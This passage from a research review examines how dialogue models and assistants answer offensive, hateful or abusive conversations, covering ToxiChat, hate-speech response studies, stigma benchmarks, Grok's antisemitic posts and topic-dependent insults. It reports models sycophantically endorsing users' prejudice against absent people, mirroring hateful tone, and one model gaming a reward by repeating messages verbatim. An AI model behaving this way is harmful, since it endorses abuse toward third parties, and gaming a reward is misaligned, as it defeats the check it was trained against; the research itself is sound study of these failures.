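For stance, the observed disagreement was about 0.149, so an alpha of 0.22 implies an expected disagreement of about 0.19. The workers therefore agreed 85% of the time, compared with about 81% if they had chosen answers at random in the same overall proportions.

Combining five people's answers improves the labels. Baheti and colleagues compared the combined labels with one annotator's careful labels and obtained F1 scores of 0.91 for offence and 0.94 for stance, though this small check covered only 40 threads. Under the two-out-of-five rule, some of the 179 replies seemed harmless to most of the people who read them. The rule is a defensible way to count condescension, because people vary widely in how readily they notice it, but a stricter rule would have given smaller numbers.

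### Agreement as a second route

Most of the offensive replies in ToxiChat insulted someone directly, and others agreed with an offensive comment. Baheti and colleagues found that Reddit users agreed with 41.62% of the offensive comments they answered, but with only 12.89% of the safe ones. In an automated check of 5 million threads, agreement was about three times as common after offensive comments as after safe ones in each of six months.

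They suggest this happens because people who dislike an offensive comment tend to keep quiet. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 people read a hateful comment and 20 agree with it. Ten of those 20 reply to say so. Most of the other 80 don't want an argument, and only 14 reply. Ten of the 24 replies, or 42%, then express agreement, although only 20% of the readers agreed.

A model trained on the thread learns from the 24 replies but not from the 76 people who said nothing. Even if it estimates the probabilities perfectly, it will give agreement a probability of 42%, about twice the share of readers who agreed. Baheti and colleagues did not test this explanation. People who gather in like-minded forums would produce the same pattern, and the model would learn it either way.

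Both DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Humans were more than three times as likely, so the models reproduced the human tendency in a weaker form rather than amplifying it, though their incoherent replies may have reduced the effect.

Training a model to be polite does not necessarily help. Facebook first trained its Blender chatbot on 1.5 billion Reddit threads, then fine-tuned it on about 5,000 polite conversations meant to teach it personality, empathy and how to use knowledge. Baheti and colleagues had people compare its replies with DialoGPT's in 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment.

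| | Offensive | Agreed with the comment | Disagreed | Made sense in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 65.2% |
| Blender | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 91.2% |

Blender was offensive about half as often but agreed more often. Many of its replies opened with "I know right?", including one to a man's rant about women on dating sites. This generic opening is pleasant in most conversations, but it is an endorsement when it follows a hateful comment.

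Blender agreed more often than DialoGPT partly because its replies made more sense, so more of them took a side. It also disagreed twice as often, for the same reason. When Blender took a side, it agreed 64% of the time, compared with 75% for DialoGPT, so polite fine-tuning may have made the model slightly less inclined to agree. But fine-tuning also made the agreement more coherent, and users are more likely to take a coherent reply seriously.

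Zhang and colleagues tried to make DialoGPT's replies less bland by rewarding it for replies from which the user's message could be guessed. The model soon settled on repeating the message word for word, since that made guessing very easy. They gave up this training method and used ease of guessing only to choose among finished replies. In a hostile conversation, a model rewarded for repetition would return the user's abuse unchanged.

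Dinan and colleagues conclude that cleaner data and better modelling choices might stop a system from starting abuse, but that a system must recognise abuse to avoid endorsing it. They cite Cercas Curry and Rieser, who found that models trained on cleaned data produced less offensive text but still handled abusive users badly. Some replies seemed flirtatious, and others were aggressive in return.

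### How later models answer hateful messages

Models from 2023 and 2024 differed greatly in how they answered hate speech. In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2025) sent seven of them more than 26,000 hateful messages without any instructions. Some messages came from CONAN, a collection that contains mostly prejudice without slurs, and the rest came from a collection with many slurs and much slang.

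A classifier first marked which answers were hateful. The researchers then took 100 messages from each collection, each with an answer from at least one model that the classifier had marked as hateful, and had people sort the answers by hand. In each table cell, the first figure is for CONAN and the second is for the collection with more slurs. "Counter-speech" means that the answer argued against the hate.

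| Model | Hate speech | Counter-speech | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 80% / 56% | 1% / 27% | 0% / 0% |
| Mistral | 69% / 68% | 14% / 4% | 1% / 1% |
| LLaMA 3 | 55% / 61% | 22% / 15% | 0% / 1% |
| Vicuna | 4% / 58% | 84% / 16% | 3% / 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% / 7% | 96% / 67% | 2% / 13% |
| GPT-4 | 0% / 0% | 71% / 86% | 2% / 4% |
| Gemini Pro | 1% / 1% | 10% / 66% | 81% / 28% |

The remaining answers asked a follow-up question, gave information or changed the subject. The percentages overstate how often these models produced hate speech in general, because the researchers selected messages that had already caused problems. The classifier's figures for the full collections are no more reliable. It marked 21.4% of Gemini's answers to the slur-heavy messages as hateful, but people judged only 1 in 100 hateful in the selected sample, which should have contained more hate.

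Vicuna is the most informative case because it is a fine-tuned LLaMA 2 model. On CONAN it argued back 84% of the time, while LLaMA 2 mostly joined in. On messages full of slurs the two were about equally bad. Fine-tuning had changed how the model replied to the style of hatred in CONAN, but not how it replied to slurs.

Some of the hateful answers may have been continuations of the user's text rather than replies to it. A model that receives a bare sentence and no instructions can treat it as the start of a text and continue it. When one message asked why gay people do not try to "heal", the answer explained their supposed reluctance to give up the "disease", as if completing an article. This tendency comes from training on running text as much as from training on conversation, and it would appear less in a product that clearly marks the user's turn.

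Piot and Parapar also rewrote 100 of the CONAN messages in polite language while keeping their meaning. Readers judged 26% of LLaMA 2's answers hateful, 15% of Mistral's and 4% of GPT-4's. Models therefore seem to respond with less open hatred when the message is polite. Politeness also makes hatred harder to detect, since the classifier recognised 75% of the original messages as hate speech but only 17% of the polite versions.

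When a user expresses prejudice politely, a model may agree with it instead. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SDARE-Bench*, studied requests that rest on a stigma, a mark of disgrace that people attach to a condition or circumstance. In an invented example, a user asks for a tactful way to tell a neighbour with a criminal record that the book club is full. The model can write a kind message and still help to exclude the neighbour.

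The researchers used language models to write 1,138 single requests and 1,388 group chats covering 93 kinds of stigma, including harmless versions for comparison. Each group chat had four speakers and ended with a request for advice or wording. The researchers kept only items that passed five detectors of harmful content. They then collected replies from eight models with publicly available weights and judged those replies with a classifier trained on 1,392 expert-labelled replies.

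On average, 31% of replies to single users and 69% of replies in group chats expressed stigma. Only 14.6% and 4.8%, respectively, pushed back. These averages include the harmless versions, where the classifier flagged just 14 cases of added stigma across all eight models. In almost all the stigmatising replies, the models were therefore going along with prejudice already present in the conversation.

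When the user expressed the stigma, 69.0% of replies to single requests expressed it too. The figure fell to 12.8% when the user was the target, although it was 25.0% for targets who had turned the stigma on themselves. Fong and colleagues read this as a sign of sycophancy, a tendency to side with whoever is asking. The harm in these conversations fell mostly on people who were not taking part in them.

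Replies expressed stigma more often under social pressure. In ordinary group chats with a stigmatising speaker, a target, a supporter of the stigma and a defender of the target, 79.9% of replies expressed stigma. When the researchers replaced the target and the defender with two more supporters, the figure rose to 97.5%. To check that the rest of the chat was not triggering the classifier, they put harmless replies into 100 of these conversations, and the classifier flagged none of them.

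The models often failed even when they could recognise stigma. When Fong and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.1 whether a group chat contained stigma, it answered correctly 98% of the time, but its own replies to the group chats expressed stigma in 65% of cases and pushed back in only 10%. Recognition may be necessary, as Dinan and colleagues argued, but it was not enough to prevent stigmatising replies here.

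The cause may also be different from the one in ToxiChat. DialoGPT agreed with offensive comments because people who answer such comments on Reddit tend to agree with them. An assistant has also been trained to do what users ask, so it may comply when asked to word a cruel message nicely. Either kind of training could produce the same reply, and SDARE-Bench cannot distinguish between them. It also did not include the best-known commercial assistants.

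### When the user abuses the assistant

Users with ordinary requests can also be hostile. Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that 5% to 30% of what users write to conversational systems is abusive. If assistants had simply learned to match people's tone online, one would expect them to insult users in these exchanges.

In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight assistants in July 2026. Each conversation began with a harmless request about coding, facts, planning or writing. Over five turns the user moved from frustration to insults and then to sustained personal abuse, while the task stayed the same. The researchers ran 48 of these conversations with each assistant, half in English and half in Chinese, and three other language models classified the replies.

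The researchers separated several reactions that people often group together as refusal. An assistant "left" if it said it would not continue and offered no way to resume. It "stepped back" if it paused or withdrew but offered a way to return. They also recorded whether the reply did any work on a task and whether it objected to the user's tone. The table gives the results for the fifth turn.

| Assistant | Left | Stepped back | Did some work | Objected to the tone |
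|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 33% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 15% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 17% | 65% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 92% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 79% | 75% |

Gemini's typical farewell, "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", is a stock phrase that could follow any abusive message. The two Claude models always said they were still available, but usually did no work on the task in that reply. Grok 4.5 mostly objected to the tone and continued the task. Habits learned from shared internet data are unlikely to be the only reason the models responded so differently to identical provocation. The differences probably reflect what each company trained or instructed its assistant to do, though the study could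 not distinguish between training and instructions.

Nearly all the departures came at the fifth turn, and none came in the first three. Guey and colleagues also ran a smaller set of conversations in which the user was frustrated throughout but never insulting. On the two tasks the sets shared, assistants left 1 of 64 frustrated users and 11 of 96 abusive ones. The sets also differed in other ways, but assistants seldom left users who were only frustrated.

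The classification had no category for returned insults, so it cannot show how often, if ever, an assistant returned one. It was also more reliable for leaving (F1 score of 0.84 against human labels) than for stepping back (about 0.65).

### Learned habits and instructions

Developers give most commercial assistants standing instructions that users usually cannot see. These instructions can bring out or suppress learned habits. In July 2025, a change of instructions brought out such a habit in Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers people on the social network X. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

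xAI published an explanation a few days later. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as blaming an update "independent of the underlying language model". For 16 hours, outdated code had made the bot susceptible to the posts of X users, including extremist ones.

The company said it found the responsible instructions by removing parts of the system to see what changed. Willison (2025), a software developer, reprinted the three it identified. One told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

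None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI said the harm came from combining them with hostile threads, because the bot prioritised matching earlier posts and so reinforced any hate speech in them. The same line about tone would have done no harm in a thread about gardening. The goal of producing engaging, human-sounding replies was not new.

xAI's explanation does not clear the model altogether. An instruction to match a hateful tone works only on a model that has learned what hateful posts sound like. A researcher in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* says that a model which met such content in training can mimic "the worst offenders on the internet". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, likewise concludes that both training and instructions probably played a part. She also reports that xAI had told Grok, over the preceding holiday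 weekend, not to avoid politically incorrect claims. And the company had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text, which it could delete at once, and not the model it was selling.

Grok's posts that day resembled DialoGPT's replies in hostile threads, but the causes were different. DialoGPT had no standing instructions and followed a thread's tone because the people in its training data did. Changing that would have meant retraining the model or controlling its output. Grok had an explicit instruction to reflect the tone. GPT-3 in ToxiChat falls between the two, since the researchers had told it that the text came from Reddit, and some of its rudeness may have been a fair imitation of what they asked for.

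The best way to separate a model's habits from the effect of its instructions is to change the instructions and keep the model the same. xAI's experiments did this, though on a system that was already misbehaving. Piot and Parapar did it in the opposite direction, by adding an instruction not to produce hate speech. On CONAN, the share of answers that their classifier marked as hateful fell from 68.2% to 0.6% for LLaMA 2 and from 59.3% to 0.6% for Mistral. Because the models themselves were unchanged, the habit presumably remained and would return if a developer left the instruction out.

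Users can also prompt toxic replies. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from X threads in which Grok took part between March and October 2025. The toxicity detector Detoxify flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. Three people read all 366 and found that toxic replies were rarely unprompted and tended to follow one of two patterns. In the first, a user had asked for a persona. For example, one user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words, and Grok did so. In the second, a user had been abusive or profane and Grok replied in the same style. One such reply was an accurate explanation, full of swearing, of why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water.

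Some of the flagged replies were more harmful. One told a user "you're too lazy to even craft your own nonsense", which is an ad hominem. Unlike the personas, the mirroring was mostly not instructed, although for part of this period xAI also told Grok to reflect the tone of a post. The collection cannot show how much of the mirroring would have happened without that instruction.

The rate of 0.09% is almost certainly too low. Detoxify flagged no identity attacks, even though the collection covers 8 July, when Grok was posting praise of Hitler. Migliarini and colleagues note that X may have removed the worst posts before the researchers could collect them. They had also halved their sampling rate in July, to about 150 conversations every six hours, so they could have collected only about 400 conversations from the 16 hours of the faulty update. Detoxify is also not a good test for politely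 worded contempt. Every stigmatising message in SDARE-Bench had passed Detoxify before Fong and colleagues showed it to a model.

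## Do models insult more when the topic concerns a marginalised group?

Sheng and colleagues found that DialoGPT produced personal attacks more often in reply to posts about Black Lives Matter or #MeToo than in reply to posts about veganism or working from home. Human replies to the same posts followed the same pattern, with a wider gap between topics. This comparison remains the most direct evidence on whether a dialogue model's insults depend on the topic, but it does not settle what causes the difference.

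### The posts and the labels

Sheng and colleagues collected 14,585 English Twitter posts, each with a human reply, dating from 7 August to 29 October 2020. They found the posts by hashtag: 4,037 on Black Lives Matter (BLM), 2,859 on #MeToo, 3,697 on veganism and 3,992 on working from home. They then used the medium-sized DialoGPT to generate a reply to each post and named the combined dataset AdHomInTweets.

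They expected any controversial topic to attract attacks, so they wanted one that did not directly concern a marginalised group. They chose veganism, which Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *Before Name-calling*, had found among the topics with the most ad hominems on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum. They used working from home as the uncontroversial topic.

Their six categories of attack also build on that Reddit study. They included ignorance and condescension to cover subtler put-downs, and counted only attacks on the writer of the post. The last two columns give the number of labels in the first round of annotation.

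| Category | Example | Human replies | DialoGPT replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "Did you even read this?" | 62 | 46 |
| Condescension | "Can you stay out of grown folks' business" | 35 | 10 |
| Trolling or lying | "You must be a troll." | 26 | 22 |
| Bias | "You're racist because you focus on race." | 25 | 5 |
| Stupidity | "That's a dumb thing to say." | 17 | 8 |
| Other | "You're better than this." | 33 | 44 |

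Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in the United States and Canada labelled the pairs, spending 15 to 20 seconds on each. The first round covered 2,400 pairs, 300 for each combination of topic and source. Attacks are fairly rare, so the researchers drew half of each 300 from replies containing a "you" phrase, such as "you are", "your" or "can you", and half from the rest.

To find more attacks in the next two rounds, the researchers trained a classifier on the existing labels, used it to pick out likely attacks and likely non-attacks, and sent workers equal numbers of both. Attacks on people posting about veganism or working from home were still scarce, so in a fourth round the researchers attached replies that workers had already called attacks to posts on those two topics, and kept the pairs that most workers still considered attacks.

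Individual workers agreed fairly well with the majority, with an F1 score of 0.87. This score somewhat overstates the agreement if each worker's own vote counted towards the majority. The researchers did not record whether the workers belonged to marginalised groups, and they acknowledge that a person's experience may affect what they recognise as an attack.

### What people counted

The first round gives the best comparison between the model and people, because the researchers selected both sets of replies the same way and workers judged all of them.

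| Topic | Labels on human replies | Labels on DialoGPT replies |
|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter | 91 | 56 |
| #MeToo | 87 | 36 |
| Veganism | 17 | 28 |
| Working from home | 3 | 15 |

DialoGPT's replies received far fewer labels than human replies on BLM and #MeToo, but more on veganism and working from home. The difference on veganism could be chance, but the difference on working from home, 15 labels against 3, probably is not. Between BLM and working from home, labels fell by a factor of 30 on human replies and by a factor of less than 4 on DialoGPT's.

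The model produced far fewer insults than people did in response to posts about BLM and #MeToo, which suggests that it does not amplify people's hostility towards posts about marginalised groups. It seems instead to be hostile by default across topics, including those on which people are seldom rude. It did amplify insults on working from home, where it produced more than comparable humans, but that topic does not concern a marginalised group.

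The kinds of attack fit this reading. "Ignorance" and "other" made up two-thirds of the labels for DialoGPT's attacks, compared with about half of those for human attacks. People made accusations of bias five times as often as the model did, and 24 of their 25 accusations were on BLM or #MeToo posts. An accusation of racism makes most sense in reply to a post related to race, whereas "Did you even read this?" can follow any post. The evidence is only suggestive, because "other" covers everything from vulgar insults to "You're better than this."

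Workers could give one reply several labels, so 91 labels may represent fewer than 91 hostile replies. The counts also can't be read as rates, because of how replies with "you" phrases were sampled. Suppose that, for both people and the model, 30% of replies with a "you" phrase and 5% of other replies are attacks. Each sample of 300 would then contain about 52 attacks. But if people used such phrases in 20% of all their replies and the model used them in 50%, the true rates would be 10% for people and 17.5% for the model. Identical counts could therefore come from very different rates, and Sheng and colleagues do not report how often each source used the phrases.

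### What the classifier counted

To cover all the replies, Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, to label each pair of post and reply by whether the reply contained an attack. They tried to keep it from treating the topic itself as a sign of hostility by replacing hashtags with placeholders and by attaching labelled replies to random posts, which enlarged the training set from 1,346 pairs to 3,952.

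The classifier reached an F1 score of 80% on test pairs. F1 combines the share of flagged replies that are attacks with the share of attacks that the classifier flags. A similar classifier built on DialoGPT reached 72.6%. Scores for each combination of topic and source ranged from 70.6% for human replies about veganism to 88.4% for DialoGPT's replies about working from home, but these are rough because the test set had only 40 pairs for each combination.

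The table shows the percentage of replies that the classifier flagged. The last four rows are versions of DialoGPT that the researchers fine-tuned on the human replies to one topic.

| Source of replies | BLM | #MeToo | Veganism | Working from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.8 | 19.1 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| DialoGPT | 21.7 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuned on BLM | 27.5 | 24.6 | 12.4 | 7.3 |
| Fine-tuned on #MeToo | 27.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 6.2 |
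| Fine-tuned on veganism | 19.1 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned on working from home | 11.0 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The original DialoGPT insulted at almost the same rate as people on BLM and #MeToo. Its rate was about two and a half times the human rate on veganism and almost four times the human rate on working from home. As in the first round of labels, the model's rate varied less with the topic than people's did.

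However, the classifier almost certainly overcounted. Workers also labelled 100 random DialoGPT replies on each topic and found 16 attacks for BLM, 10 for #MeToo, 4 for veganism and 1 for working from home. The classifier's percentages are higher for every topic, by 5.7 to 8.5 points. The samples are small (1 attack in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%), but such a consistent excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

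This weakens the case that the model is hostile by default. In the random sample, attacks were 16 times as common on BLM as on working from home, a much larger difference than the classifier found. The classifier also seems to have made different errors on human and model replies. It flagged only 1.9% of people's replies about working from home, so few of those can have been false alarms, but most of the 7.1% it flagged among DialoGPT's replies may have been. Clumsy text may be harder to judge. Nobody labelled a matching random sample of human replies, so the first-round labels remain the better evidence that the model was ruder than people on the quiet topics.

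### Why a fairly accurate classifier can mislead

A classifier's errors distort the results most when the thing it looks for is rare. Its sensitivity is the share of real attacks that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves alone. If t is the true rate of attacks, the measured rate is

measured rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Suppose that both sensitivity and specificity are 80%, which on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless replies gives an F1 score of exactly 80%. Now apply the classifier to two topics:

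- If 5% of replies are attacks, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.04 + 0.19 = 23%.
- If 15% of replies are attacks, it is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.12 + 0.17 = 29%.

One topic actually has three times as many attacks as the other, but their measured rates are similar. On the topic with fewer attacks, missed attacks lower the measured rate by only 1 percentage point, while false alarms raise it by 19. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation, where the false-positive rate accounts for most of the error when violations are rare.

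If the error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction reverses the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the calmer topic this gives (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 5%. But the correction needs error rates from the same kind of text, and the classifier's test score doesn't provide them. With a specificity of 80%, the classifier would have flagged at least 20% of replies on any topic, but it flagged only 1.9% of people's replies about working from home. It evidently wrongly flagged far fewer ordinary replies than the invented example assumes, perhaps because the researchers had selected many of the test pairs for looking like attacks.

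Error rates that are the same for every topic shrink a difference but cannot create one. In the example, a true gap of 10 points became a measured gap of 6. Error rates that vary with the topic are more dangerous because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that 10% of replies on BLM and 10% of replies on working from home are attacks, and that the classifier catches 80% of them. If it wrongly flags 15% of harmless replies on BLM but only 5% on working from home, it will flag 21.5% of all replies on BLM and 12.5% on working from home.

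*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found, in 1.25 million news comments, that all seven language models studied were too quick to flag comments containing "you" as toxic. Claude Haiku, a model from Anthropic, flagged 12% of harmless comments without the word and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while the human labels showed it falling slightly.

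The same could happen with BERT if replies about BLM address the poster more often than replies about working from home do. The first-round sample reduces this risk somewhat because it added many harmless "you" replies to the classifier's training data, but Sheng and colleagues do not report the classifier's error rate on such replies for each topic. Identity can also affect such scores. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) found that, in a dataset of online comments, scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, correlated with whether a comment disclosed an identity.

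The classifier's errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between topics, because the workers also found many more attacks in replies about BLM and #MeToo. But the errors make the exact percentages unreliable, especially in comparisons between the model and people.

### What fine-tuning changed

The fine-tuned models in the table show how much training on a few thousand conversations can change the hostility of a model's replies. Sheng and colleagues made four copies of DialoGPT, trained each on the human replies to one topic, and had every copy answer all the posts. They concluded that models trained on topics with more ad hominems produce more of them across topics.

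That holds when the copies are compared with each other, but compared with the original DialoGPT, the effect was mostly limited to the fine-tuning topic and a similar one. Fine-tuning on BLM raised the rate by about 6 points on both BLM and #MeToo, but by less than half a point on veganism and working from home. After fine-tuning on #MeToo, the rate on working from home fell slightly.

Fine-tuning on a calm topic had a much broader effect. The copy trained on replies about working from home produced attacks about half as often as the original on BLM and #MeToo, and the proportional drop was even larger on the other two topics. Its fine-tuning data included no replies to posts about racism, so part of the original model's hostility must have been a general tendency that training on polite conversation about any subject could weaken. But the topic still mattered, since the rate of attacks on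 BLM was at least three times the rate on working from home in every version.

Human labels only weakly support this improvement. In random samples of 400 replies, workers found 24 attacks from the copy fine-tuned on working from home and 31 from the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some replies seem to bring in an argument from another topic. Someone posted that all a girl wants is a white or silver mechanical keyboard at a reasonable price. The copy fine-tuned on #MeToo generated a reply questioning whether she knew "what the word privilege is". The reply partly responds to the post, since it also objects to the remark about girls, but the accusation about privilege fits a different conversation.

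Each copy answered the same posts as the people whose replies it had learned from, so the table also allows a rough test of amplification that Sheng and colleagues did not discuss. On BLM, the classifier flagged 20.8% of the human replies and 27.5% of the copy's. The figures were 19.1% and 25.5% for #MeToo, 4.7% and 6.3% for veganism, and 1.9% for both on working from home. On every topic except working from home, the classifier flagged the copy's replies about a third more often than the human ones.

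This justifies investigating amplification but doesn't prove it. The gaps on BLM and #MeToo are about as large as the classifier's overcount on DialoGPT's replies, and the copies retained what DialoGPT had learned from Reddit. A proper test would have people label random samples of both sets of replies. In the Reddit threads that Baheti and colleagues studied, DialoGPT was less offensive overall than people.

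*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with newer models. The study had six models imitate 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US election and answer the tweets those users had answered. The models wrote few toxic replies when they had only a user's political leaning. When they instead had the user's profile and a sample of past tweets, they wrote more toxic replies than the users themselves. Whether a model amplifies toxicity can therefore depend on the information it has about the person it is imitating. Because the models were imitating users, these results show how they caricature people rather than how they answer by default.

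### What a hashtag cannot reveal

Anyone can use a hashtag, so a difference in insults between topics does not necessarily mean a difference between groups of people. *Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling in the Me Too Twitter Hashtag Activism* (2020) estimated that 53% of the people posting under #MeToo were women, compared with 52% of Twitter users in general. An insult to a randomly chosen participant would therefore be directed at a man almost half the time. In *Characterizing the Demographics Behind the #BlackLivesMatter Movement*, Olteanu, Weber and Gatica-Perez (2015) found that African Americans engaged with that hashtag more than other groups did and were also more active, but its users also included organisations and people of other races.

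Opponents use the hashtags too. One post in AdHomInTweets called Black Lives Matter a terrorist group and praised the Proud Boys, a far-right organisation, as peaceful. A modified DialoGPT replied that it had found "the anti terrorism expert". Under the study's rules, this sarcasm counts as an attack on someone posting about Black Lives Matter, but it hardly adds to the burden on Black activists.

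The tone of the posts may also matter. The reply "Nice try, kiddo" was to a post that began "You're the reason we need the #MeToo movement", an accusation. People are more likely to reply rudely to an accusation than to a joke about microwaving fish, and a model trained on their conversations would learn to do the same. If posts about BLM and #MeToo contained more accusations, some of the difference would come from their tone rather than from the group concerned. Comparing posts of similar tone would help to separate the two effects.

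The choice of topics also makes it hard to tell whether controversy or marginalisation made the difference. BLM and #MeToo are controversial and directly concern marginalised groups, veganism is controversial only, and working from home is neither. The study has no uncontroversial topic that concerns a marginalised group, such as lessons in sign language. It also has no topic as fiercely contested as BLM that does not concern one, such as a disputed decision in a football final. Veganism was a mild test of controversy, since the classifier flagged just 4.7% of human replies about it. The study has thousands of posts, but adding more on the same four topics would not solve this problem.

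The definition of an attack affects the comparison too. Correcting a person's grammar counts as an accusation of ignorance, and ignorance was DialoGPT's largest category. Without that whole category, the first-round labels are:

| Topic | Human replies | DialoGPT replies |
|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter | 68 | 37 |
| #MeToo | 56 | 21 |
| Veganism | 9 | 21 |
| Working from home | 3 | 10 |

Without the category that includes "Do you even know what you're saying", DialoGPT's replies have exactly as many labels on veganism as on #MeToo, while people's replies still have six times as many on #MeToo. Removing the whole category is too drastic, because that question is plainly an attack. But the result shows that the model's supposed extra hostility on topics about marginalised groups depends heavily on what is counted, and that much of it comes from replies about BLM.

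### Changing the group and keeping the message

A better way to isolate the effect of a group is to change only the words associated with it. In *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019) did this with 300,000 pairs of Twitter messages for each comparison. In one, they replaced male words with female ones, such as "he" with "she". In another, they replaced standard English words with ones they took to represent African American English, such as "this" with "dis". They considered a model fair if its replies to both versions had the same average score, for instance on offensiveness.

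The study tested two models trained on about 2.5 million Twitter conversations. The generative model wrote replies word by word, and the retrieval model chose from 500,000 existing replies. The table gives the percentage of replies that a classifier labelled offensive.

| Model | Male words | Female words | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | 36.8 | 40.1 | 26.1 | 27.1 |
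| Retrieval | 21.1 | 23.8 | 12.4 | 16.4 |

Both models gave offensive replies more often to the versions with female or African American English words. With so many pairs, chance is not a plausible explanation. *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (2020) found the same for gender in two sets of conversations. In one, 17.5% of replies to male messages and 22.3% of replies to female messages were offensive. In the other, the rates were 21.3% for male messages and 27.3% for female messages.

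Liu and colleagues also found that both models gave less varied replies to female and African American English messages, as measured by the share of distinct words and word pairs. The retrieval model's score fell from 3.18% to 2.42% when the gendered words in messages were changed to female ones. This is one of the few results that connect the genericness of replies with the group involved, although the researchers did not check whether the repeated replies were also the offensive ones.

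The pairs remove differences of topic and tone, but they have other problems. "She has a really cute laugh" gives the model information about the woman in the message, not about the person who wrote it. Some of the dialect substitutions, such as "supafly" for "very good", are close to caricature, and a model may respond badly to them because they are odd. The classifier can also make mistakes, such as treating dialect words repeated in a reply as offensive.

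Changing a few words had an effect of 1 to 6 points, while DialoGPT's replies on BLM and on working from home differed by almost 15 points according to the classifier in AdHomInTweets. The models and classifiers differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the difference between topics comes from something other than words that identify a group.

In a newer version of the paired design, the speaker states their identity. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a sentence such as "I'm gay", "I'm White" or "I'm a teacher" to the start of social media posts about distress or suicidal thoughts. The added sentences cover nine marginalised identities, four majority ones and two occupations as controls, and each post also has a version with no added sentence. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and the older GPT-4o-mini, answered every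 version.

Whether the person had a marginalised or majority identity made little overall difference to how often the models refused to engage with the posts about suicide, recognised the risk or pointed to a crisis service. But when the identity was marginalised, several models more often attributed the distress to hardship connected with it, even though nothing in the post supported this. Goel and colleagues did not count insults. These assumptions often appeared in otherwise sympathetic replies, so a study of newer models that counted only hostile replies would miss many of them.

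### How generic were the insults?

Sheng and colleagues did not measure how many of DialoGPT's insults were generic. The nearest thing in their study is a list of phrases that occur much more often in attacks than in other replies. They gave each phrase of three to five words a salience score:

salience = (count in attacks + λ) / (count in other replies + λ)

They set λ to 0.5, which prevents division by zero when a phrase never occurs in other replies. The phrases that scored highest for attacks were "serious or not" (15), "don't know what" (13), and "how can you", "you're a troll" and "you're being a" (11 each).

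These scores can come from very few examples, because they measure how strongly a phrase leans towards attacks rather than how common it is. Six occurrences in attacks and none elsewhere would give (6 + 0.5) / (0 + 0.5) = 13, the score of "don't know what". Three occurrences against none would give 7, which is still above the 5.5 a phrase needed to count as salient. The labelled replies came from both people and DialoGPT, so the list can't be used to identify which phrases the model itself tended to repeat. The researchers used the list to steer DialoGPT away from similar wording.

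The list does show how close a generic insult can be to a dull reply. "I don't know what you're talking about" and "You don't know what you're talking about" differ only in the first word. Both contain "don't know what", and both can follow almost any message.

Other evidence hints that many of the insults were generic. Sheng and colleagues mention that relatively few replies depended on the post to count as attacks, but they give no number. However, they report that their classifier did worse when it could not see the post, so the post mattered in at least some cases. Their fourth round of labelling came close to measuring the generic share directly, because it tested whether insults were still attacks when moved to new posts. The share that were still attacks would have been a useful estimate, but they did not publish it.

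A fuller version of that test could settle the question. Researchers could take, say, 200 of DialoGPT's insults and 200 from people, and show each one under its original post, another post on the same topic, and a post on a different topic. Workers who did not know which pairing was original would judge whether the reply was an attack and whether it made sense as an answer. Both judgements matter because "You're racist because you focus on race" is still an attack under a post about office chairs, but not a sensible reply. If 85% of the model's insults passed both checks under a different topic, compared with 40% of people's, the model's insults would be more generic. Researchers should also test civil replies this way, to see whether the insults are any more generic than the rest of the model's output.

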